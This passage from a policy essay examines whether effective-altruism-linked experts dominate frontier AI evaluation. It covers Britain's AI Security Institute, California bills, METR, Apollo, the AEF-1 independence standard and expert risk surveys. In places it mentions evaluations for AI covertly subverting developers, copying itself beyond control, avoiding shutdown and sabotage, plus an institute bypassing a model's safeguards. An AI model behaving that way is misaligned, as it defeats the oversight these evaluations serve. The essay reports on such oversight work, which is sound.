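Leung is the best British example for the Placement premise. BusinessCloud reports that she was head of research and partnerships from 2017 to 2020 at GovAI, which Politico counts among the EA-linked bodies. In August 2025 she also replaced Clifford as Starmer's AI adviser. Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, writes that she was to report directly to Starmer and split her time between Downing Street and the institute. Whatever she believes about extinction, someone from the community was then both overseeing the institute's tests and advising the prime minister on AI.

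When the government appointed Hogarth, it said that he would sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or tools to make them safe. That is a reasonable remedy for a financial conflict of interest, but it doesn't address his beliefs about AI, which were presumably why the government wanted him.

The AI Security Institute pays its staff from public funds, so unlike METR's staff or the Horizon fellows, they do not depend on a donor for their salaries. Its budget is also large for the field, at about $80 million a year based on figures in AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the government has not said how much of this will go to the institute. The institute says it has also awarded more than £15 million in grants,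 which give outside researchers an alternative to funding from Coefficient Giving.

The institute describes itself as "like a startup in the government". *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical people into the civil service despite paying less than private companies. The pay gap probably affects who applies. An engineer who could earn several times as much at a laboratory needs another reason to join. She may want public experience or to live in London, but a common reason must be that she thinks the risks are serious. Public money removes the dependence on donors but doesn't remove this kind of selection.

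### What the new name changed

In February 2025 Starmer's government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focused on", including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. He said its work did not centre on free speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which his department handled elsewhere. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that the institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, and that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was disappointed.

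The new remit answered the Lords committee's complaint better than the open letter's. It gave crime and cyberattacks higher priority and expressly left discrimination to others. Severe risk from AI itself remained a concern. On 30 November 2026 the government published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's two directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). In the passages that The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes, the directors say that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control it, though they "remain highly uncertain". They also say there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

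A critic could take that last remark as a sign that an affirmative safety requirement would, for now, rule out much more capable models. But a former ministerial adviser and a career civil servant signed the letter. It doesn't show whether the community's outlook has spread to the administrators who work alongside it, much as James Kwak thought bankers' views spread to their regulators, or whether the administrators looked at the evidence and found it worrying.

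### What it may decide

AISI cannot approve or refuse a model. It tests models before release with the developers' consent and has no legal power to compel them to take part. In September 2026 the White House asked American laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that testing then resumed, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

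If the institute's testers had concluded that Argon was too dangerous to release, they could have told Google, which might have fixed the fault or delayed the launch. Companies have fixed many of the vulnerabilities the institute has shown them. The testers could also have told ministers, but ministers would have had no statutory power to stop Google. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defined the institute's role as building evidence "to inform government decision making" in an answer carried by Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

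The institute still has considerable influence on ministers. Burnham quoted the directors' letter to a committee of MPs on the day it appeared, and promised to make AI safety the main business of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. If it does, its staff will be drafting criteria that other governments might adopt. That is closer to what critics fear than anything Paul Christiano did in Washington, although the governments would still have to agree.

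The Ada Lovelace Institute has criticised the method as well as the remit. *Under the radar?* (2024), which drew on interviews with 16 experts, found that existing evaluations are useful but easy to game, and are often poor predictors of how a model will behave once people are using it. Weak tests leave more to the tester's judgement, so this criticism also strengthens the Discretion premise. But the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposed remedies involve giving public bodies more power, the opposite of what the American critics want.

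The institute also faces two pressures on its independence, both of which favour leniency. Like METR, it needs the companies' goodwill, and it belongs to a department that wants AI to make Britain richer. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making the institute an arm's-length body, but keeping it technical and without regulatory powers.

### The law at the end of 2026

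Britain still has no law governing the safety of frontier models, though Labour promised one before it won the 2024 election. In October 2026 Narayan told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control, and said the government would legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied, in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

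Her first point may be out of date. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported later that month that the government had added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Downing Street's summary of the bill at the end of November mentions hospitals, energy, water, data centres and the reporting of attacks within 24 hours, but not this power. Parliament has not yet passed the bill. Even if Smith is right, a power to inspect would not require developers to prove that their models are safe.

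MPs have proposed something close to that duty. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of agreed risk thresholds, safety evidence before release, and any power to halt a deployment. The committee has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the proposed law would require developers of high-risk systems to substantiate their safety claims. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator could delay or prohibit a release. Firms and the public would be entitled to know who had set a limit, on what evidence, and how to challenge it.

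This is nearly Jeffrey's division of labour, with a third body added to enforce the result. It answers much of the Placement premise, because no expert would choose the acceptable-risk threshold. But the estimates would still come from AISI, and ministers who lack technical knowledge would struggle to dispute them.

On the evidence so far, committed people had a large part in founding the institute, some of them have designed its tests, and its wages favour applicants who worry about AI. But civil servants and politicians have also used it to get expertise they badly lacked, put their own people in charge of it and changed its remit when they wanted to. The British record therefore supports Placement for the people who write the tests, but not for anyone with power to refuse a model, since nobody in Britain has that power. The new regulator would be the harder case, because it would have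 to hire people who understand frontier models, and in Britain most of them work at AISI, at the laboratories, or at firms and think tanks such as Apollo Research and GovAI that have grown up around the institute.

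## The outside evaluators who write and apply the tests

Private organisations already test many of the most advanced AI models, although no official in Washington or London has the power to block one. A new regulator would probably hire these organisations' staff or borrow their methods, so the charge is closer to describing current practice among them than in government. In 2024 California nearly gave such organisations a legal role.

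### Senate Bill 1047 and Gray Swan

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. Its first version asked developers to determine, before training a very large model, whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities. Those who couldn't would have had to work under extra safeguards, and a new state office would have written guidance for them. This fell a little short of an affirmative safety requirement, because developers could proceed without ruling out the danger. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's sponsors, which in California are outside groups that help write and promote a bill. Dan Hendrycks directs the centre, which got most of its money from Open Philanthropy.

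That July the news site Pirate Wires reported that Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up selling tools to assess the risks of AI systems. The bill would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year, and Gray Swan could have competed for the work. Hendrycks gave up his shares. He told TechCrunch he did it "to send a clear signal", and he challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to prove their motives by doing the same.

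Giving up the shares removed the financial conflict but not the concern about his beliefs, and his organisation remained a sponsor. The shares had given him a reason to want a great deal of testing but little reason to want a ban, because an auditor earns nothing from models that nobody builds.

The bill the legislature passed in August 2024 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It replaced the new office with a nine-member board, which would have approved the rules for auditors. One seat was for an expert in AI safety, and others were for the AI industry, open-source developers and specialists in weapons and cybersecurity. Auditors would have checked whether developers complied with the law. Developers would have judged for themselves whether a release carried an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and a court could have disagreed if the state's attorney general sued.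 So even if Gray Swan had won every contract, it would not have set the acceptable-risk threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

### METR and its neighbours

The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers, and SecureBio tests what models know about biology. Transluce builds tools for examining models' behaviour, and the company Goodfire studies models' internal workings.

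Ordinary consultancies have also entered the field. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture staff would work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools at large companies. Few people would suspect Accenture of ties to effective altruism, but it has a more obvious commercial reason to please Anthropic than METR does.

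METR began in 2022 as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's research group, and became independent in 2023. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organiser. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts its share at about $17 million of the $38 million raised for joint work with RAND on detecting dangerous capabilities.

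METR's funding was $13.6 million in 2024. By August 2026 it had announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* converts this to an annual rate of $142 million, but that conversion is unreliable because donors often promise several years' money at once.

METR's donors are more varied than the charge suggests. Besides pooled funds with links to effective altruism, it lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. Coefficient Giving is not on the list. But METR gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether the foundations with no link to the movement provide half the money or a twentieth.

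METR's people are easier to connect to effective altruism. The Stanford Review reports that Barnes founded an effective altruism society in Exeter in 2015. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, is married to Christiano and used to work at Coefficient Giving. Her co-author Hjalmar Wijk came from two research groups within the movement. Some of the article's other connections are looser. For example, it calls Jason Crawford a "fellow effective altruist", although he is best known for a separate movement that wants faster technological progress. But people central to METR do have ties to effective altruism, which make it likely that its senior staff take the risk of catastrophe seriously. METR's mission statement also warns that humanity could lose control of AI systems.

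A different accusation spread in September 2026, when the writer Kevin Bass posted on X that Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic was helping to pay for METR, which then reviewed Anthropic favourably. Protos reported the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz replied that the shares were all in his foundation and did not benefit him personally. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said that the shares had not gone to Coefficient. Forbes put the holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which could be worth more than $7 billion at the company's May valuation.

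The link Bass draws from Moskovitz to METR through Coefficient looks weak, given METR's list of donors. A less direct link runs through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR has received money on the fund's recommendation, and the fund distributes money from both Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large Anthropic shareholder. This doesn't show that either man has tried to influence METR, or that any of Moskovitz's contribution went to it. But Moskovitz's reply doesn't fully resolve the worry, because a foundation that owns Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

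METR has answered its critics mainly by publishing its rules. It takes no payment from AI companies, refuses donations made by or at the direction of their employees, and says it chooses its own research methods. Its conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, requires staff to write down any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". But NPR reports that METR has also acknowledged that free computing and early access to models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with the companies, that it shares a research centre with some of their staff, and that people on one project had close personal relationships with company employees.

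Barnes explained in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that several companies give METR free access for research even when it isn't evaluating a particular model. Refusing fees makes METR less dependent on the companies it evaluates than an ordinary auditor is, but more dependent on donors. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues instead that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as they are in established industries. An evaluator has to get its money from companies, donors or governments, and critics can find a reason to distrust any of them.

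### The evaluators' standard for themselves

The evaluators have tried to settle what independence requires. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which has twelve member organisations. On 4 December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard for "minimum operating conditions". *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren, Charles Foster and others as its lead authors. Stosz heads governance at Transluce and chairs the forum.

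The AEF-1 standard concerns how evaluators work, not how dangerous a model may be. Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly, and includes specific questions about shareholdings and employment. The standard also advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days of access.

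Evaluators fill in a checklist and publish it with their report so that readers can see where the work fell short. SecureBio used the checklist in September 2026 for its tests of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days, and SecureBio cut back its plans to fit. It then got only four days, a fifth of the recommended time. Few people would have known this without the checklist, but it didn't oblige OpenAI to allow more time.

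Others describe the same weakness. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Mother Jones reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about AI catastrophe, said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that evaluators can only choose how much dignity to keep.

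These clauses are meant to expose conflicts of interest. They would do little to detect ideological capture, since an evaluator could answer every question about shares and employers honestly and still be determined to fail the model.

### Bak-Coleman's objections, clause by clause

Joe Bak-Coleman's first post, on 28 November 2026, was about the forum's members rather than its standard. He pointed out that Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs a newer organisation, Guidelight, had worked at OpenAI, at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, and at Longview Philanthropy. People involved in the forum responded by sending Bak-Coleman AEF-1. He read it and published the sequel on 3 December.

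He found 19 pages and 39 references, about a third of them to the forum members' own work, and no engagement with existing research on conflicts of interest. The policy medical editors use is about a page long. The missing research is a more serious problem than the length, because other fields have already found many of the ways people evade such rules.

AEF-1 asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman gives three cases that the question misses. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic by a team that included someone in talks with Anthropic about a job, and answered "No" to the question. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited in a report that evaluated OpenAI. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI before co-writing a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o.

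The wording supports him, since all three could truthfully answer no. But the general duty in section 2.4 to disclose potential conflicts is broad enough to cover a job negotiation, and Bak-Coleman's source for the negotiation is METR's own disclosures. Cunningham is the better example, because the report's AEF-1 checklist omits Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI. A question about the previous four years, like the one *PNAS* asks, would have covered that job.

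Section 2.2 bars a developer from controlling the evaluator that tests it, but doesn't mention the developer's rivals. Anthropic could therefore control an evaluator of OpenAI without breaking that clause, although section 2.4(3) would require the evaluator to disclose the shareholding. Bak-Coleman reads the text correctly here too. Disclosure would warn readers but wouldn't remove the incentive.

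The case of Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested in 2025, also shows that the prospect of a sale can put pressure on a company before any sale happens. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has advised Tallinn's fund on grants, relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. An evaluator considering such an offer is in much the same position as a scientist considering a job, and a clause about existing control would not cover the evaluator.

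Bak-Coleman illustrates his complaint about relatives and friends with a rag doll named Andy, who gives his sister his shares in the AI company they founded, leaves to start an evaluation group, and then evaluates her company. He says no specific question in the checklist would reveal this. An honest Andy would still have to disclose it under the general clause. But people are good at persuading themselves that their own ties don't count, which is why most such forms ask about particular relationships.

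A ban on all such ties would exclude many qualified evaluators because the field is so small. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked on nuclear power and on the British government's AI evaluations, told NPR that if you want people with expertise, "their careers have crossed". That is a good reason not to exclude everyone who once worked with somebody at Anthropic, but it doesn't justify letting a person evaluate a company while negotiating a salary there.

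Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with evaluators' need to be invited back. Disclosing that need would not help, because every evaluator who depends on an invitation has it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in California's State Assembly, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes her asking what evaluators are leaving out to keep their access.

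Finally, he objects that an evaluator's donors may own undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR's page names many donors but doesn't state which hold such stakes. An evaluator could easily close this gap by asking its largest donors and publishing the answers.

Nearly all of Bak-Coleman's criticism is about closeness to industry. He calls predictions of doom "crank claims", but he doesn't argue that believing them makes evaluators too strict. The conflicts he lists would mostly make evaluators too lenient towards a company they hope to join, return to or own part of. He expects people to reply that former employees have sold their shares and that donors have moved theirs into charities, and he answers that the public has to judge the structure, whatever the individuals intend. That is a fair point about trust, but it doesn't show that any of the evaluations he mentions reached a wrong result.

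### Inside OpenAI

An evaluator who works inside a company should depend less on what the company chooses to share. On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman pledged to give them "employee-like access" too. Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 200 signatures, asking companies to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as internal safety staff, and leave them full editorial control.

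OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly subvert OpenAI's intentions, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves the employees they may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second assessment still needs agreement |
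| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's two public reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined, which would tell readers that something was missing but not what it was.

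Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, its team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in the same article that outside researchers find their blind spots through interviews. An employee with bad news is also the person most likely to be put off by having to go through the company.

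Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors may ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

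Embedded assessments need not be so one-sided. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a written agreement on access, information handling, independence, and legal protection for the evaluator. It accepts that a developer must protect its secrets, but warns that too much control over an evaluator's access or notes could undermine the assessment. It also suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't become too familiar with the company, though this is difficult when only a few dozen organisations can do the work.

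OpenAI chose METR and Apollo, the sort of evaluators that critics expect to condemn everything. That is evidence that the company doesn't expect them to be unreasonable, but only slight evidence, because OpenAI also defined their tasks and can still release its models whatever they find.

### How a private test could acquire legal force

The companies' promises rest on a political agreement and have little legal basis. In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, the heads of six technology companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the accord when it announced the four assessors. Such a promise gives an ideologically committed evaluator little power, since the company can choose a different one.

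In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, which sets standards for "independent verification organizations" that would employ evaluators, and Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether developers of the most powerful AI systems should have to admit embedded evaluators, and on what should count as an adequate audit. If the state adopted both ideas, someone would have to define an adequate audit, and the evaluators have already written the closest thing to a definition.

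Fathom has campaigned for verification organisations, an idea that resembles a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In Fathom's version, as Scholl describes it in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private organisations to check whether developers achieve them. A developer can choose to hire a licensed organisation and, if certified, gains partial protection from lawsuits. An organisation that fails to secure the outcomes can lose its licence.

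Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks this would repeat the failure of the credit-rating agencies before 2008. Banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of loans, and an agency that refused a top rating lost the business to a more lenient competitor. An AI developer could shop around in the same way, and the verification organisations would compete to be quick and cheap.

If Scholl is right about the incentives, the scheme is also well protected against the charge. A verification organisation whose staff refused every model would have no customers, and one willing competitor would be enough to prevent a ban. To impose one, the committed experts would need to control every licensed organisation or the office that licenses them.

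The usual ways of preventing leniency would remove some of that protection. Scholl mentions assigning evaluators at random, which would stop developers from picking a lenient one but also from avoiding a fanatic. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool the money that pays evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a similar fund, initially paid for by the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. A pooled fund would make evaluators less dependent on both philanthropists and individual clients. But whoever ran it would decide which evaluators to fund, much as Coefficient's grantmakers do now.

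Kokotajlo wants evaluation to be compulsory because that would strengthen the evaluators' bargaining position. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only because the law requires it. He worries that compulsory evaluation would make it harder for assessors to persuade companies to make deeper changes.

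### Three powers that critics tend to merge

The word "evaluator" covers people who run a test, people who write its method, and people who decide what result is good enough. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) makes a related distinction between authority over design, which includes defining the harms and scoring the results, and authority over infrastructure, which means the money, computing power, data and access to models. An evaluator may have a good deal of authority over design and almost none over infrastructure.

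| Arrangement | Who runs the tests | Who writes the method | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The developer and evaluators it invites | Each for its own tests, within the developer's limits on time and access | The developer |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | The four assessors | The assessors, within an agreed scope | OpenAI |
| Senate Bill 1047 as passed | The developer, with a yearly outside audit | The developer, with state rules for auditors | The developer first, then a court if the state sued |
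| Fathom's proposal | A licensed private organisation | Mainly that organisation | The government sets the outcomes and the organisation certifies them |

Developers are open about making the decision themselves. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member companies' internal teams assess both a model's capabilities and its safeguards, and may bring in outsiders to confirm the results or add expertise. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it found a way round the model's safeguards after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external testers had confirmed this, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the institute couldn't properly test the final version. OpenAI released the model anyway, and the institute, a government evaluator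 with a large budget, could not insist on checking the fix.

The Placement premise, that committed experts hold the posts where people write and apply the criteria, is largely true of the first two powers and false of the third. But influence over method still matters a good deal. METR designed an early version of the companies' capability thresholds and says that many developers have since adopted policies built on it. A group with roots in effective altruism therefore had some influence on those policies, even though each company chose its own levels and can change them.

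The same thing could happen in law, with less chance to change it afterwards. An evaluator might report that a model completed 30% of a set of hacking tasks and add that it considers anything above 20% dangerous. The 30% is a measurement, though it depends on which tasks the evaluator chose, and the 20% is a judgement about acceptable risk. A regulator short of technical staff could easily copy both into a rule, which would bind developers to a limit that no elected official had considered.

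## Whether the experts' beliefs show in their verdicts

The Belief premise holds that AI safety experts share convictions that push them to refuse approval. Surveys can help show what the experts believe, but only the evaluators' own reports can help show whether those beliefs lead them to refuse approval.

### When a speaker's background matters

Readers can check a mathematician's published proof without knowing who pays her, so it would be a fallacy to object to her instead of the proof. But if she says she has a proof that she isn't allowed to show anyone, readers have only her word, and it is sensible to ask what she stands to gain and what she would like to be true.

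In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. The novice can compare their arguments, credentials and track records, look for interests and biases, and count how many other experts agree with each. Goldman warned that counting misleads when the experts take their views from one another. If a guru's disciples believe whatever he tells them, a hundred disciples are no better evidence than the guru alone. Many AI safety researchers learned the subject on the same forums and courses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among researchers who had learned it independently.

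Outsiders can check some of METR's findings more fully than others. When METR tested AI coding tools in 2025, it published its method and data, so a critic who distrusts it can redo the analysis. Its report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that August concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, copying itself beyond human control or sabotaging a laboratory. But METR relied partly on information that OpenAI supplied in confidence, which METR had to take on trust and readers could not check for themselves. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the text.

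Evaluators embedded in AI companies will produce more findings that outsiders can't check. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. In an interview with Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he also says he expects auditors to make friends with staff over Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

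An evaluator's ties should count for little against a published test that others can rerun on the same model. They should count for more against a finding that depends on private logs or conversations, whether that finding is alarming or reassuring.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

The broadest evidence about belief comes from AI Impacts, a research group that acknowledges its ties to the AI safety community and has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results of the latest survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. It wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 replies. The median respondent gave a 10% chance, up from 5% in 2023, that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe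 loss of human power. About a quarter put the chance at 25% or more.

Many researchers outside the community therefore also think a catastrophe is possible, but they don't necessarily give it the same priority. In the same survey, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information such as deepfakes, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question.

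Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions for the 2023 round and declined to take part. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to a related suspicion, that worried people were more likely to reply. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered a first question reached the end. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that a few enthusiasts did not produce the result. It is a weaker reply to Dietterich, because a question that suggests danger may most influence people who have never considered the subject.

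The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of existential risk. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) cites a survey by that institute in which members of the public gave a median of 5% when they answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. AI researchers are presumably harder to sway. Even so, the rise from 5% to 10% between two rounds with the same wording is probably more informative than either figure alone.

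The institute had tried a more demanding method in 2022. From June to October it ran a tournament for specialists in AI, nuclear war, biology and climate and "superforecasters", people who have predicted ordinary events unusually well. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay by a blogger more worried than either group, describes the design. Because the organisers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, they rewarded persuasive arguments, correct forecasts of nearer events and accurate guesses about other participants' answers. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 at 0.4%. The median specialist put it at 3%, and months of argument hardly changed either group's estimates.

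About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the movement's influence may well explain some of the gap between the two groups' estimates. But the nuclear specialists' estimate of extinction by nuclear war was also about seven times the superforecasters', almost the same ratio as for AI. Specialists seem to rate the danger they study highly even when it isn't effective altruism's main cause.

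Accuracy doesn't show which group to believe either. The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall on those questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The specialists gave an AI system a 9% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2%. AI systems did it in July 2025.

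In 2023 the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI to find out why they disagreed. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff and others in the movement suggested the worried participants. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was roughly 0.1%, and the worried group's was roughly 20%. The two groups expected fairly similar things of AI in the next few years, and their estimates of a very bad outcome within a thousand years were also closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. Much of the dispute was therefore about how quickly trouble would come and whether people would have time to respond. A finding by METR or a similar group that an AI could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down would have narrowed the gap in the 2100 estimates more than any other near-term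 event, but only by about a twentieth. A less dramatic test result is thus unlikely to bring a divided licensing panel to agreement.

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts called LEAP. Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. In one early result, the panel predicted that 23% of its members would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best described events. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of the scenario, then corrected it, as comments under *Introducing LEAP* record. In late spring 2026 the institute also asked about the chance of an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, treats the institute's surveys as the best attempt to answer whether AI will kill us all. It concludes "probably not", but with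 odds that remain worryingly high.

Leaders of the AI safety community are more pessimistic than most of these groups. In February 2026, the median answer among 59 people at a meeting on existential risk was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

| Group | Median estimate | What the question asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.4% | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 |
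| Specialists in the same tournament | 3% | The same |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | Extinction or similar loss of human power, with no deadline |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | The same |
| Leaders in the field, February 2026 | 25% | Extinction or permanent loss of human power before 2100, from any cause |

In a much-quoted study from June 2026, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. This is less alarming than it sounds. A catastrophe could mean $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the study itself, also states that participants could nominate colleagues and that people could volunteer, and both methods tend to bring in those who already care about the subject.

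### Worried before joining, or after?

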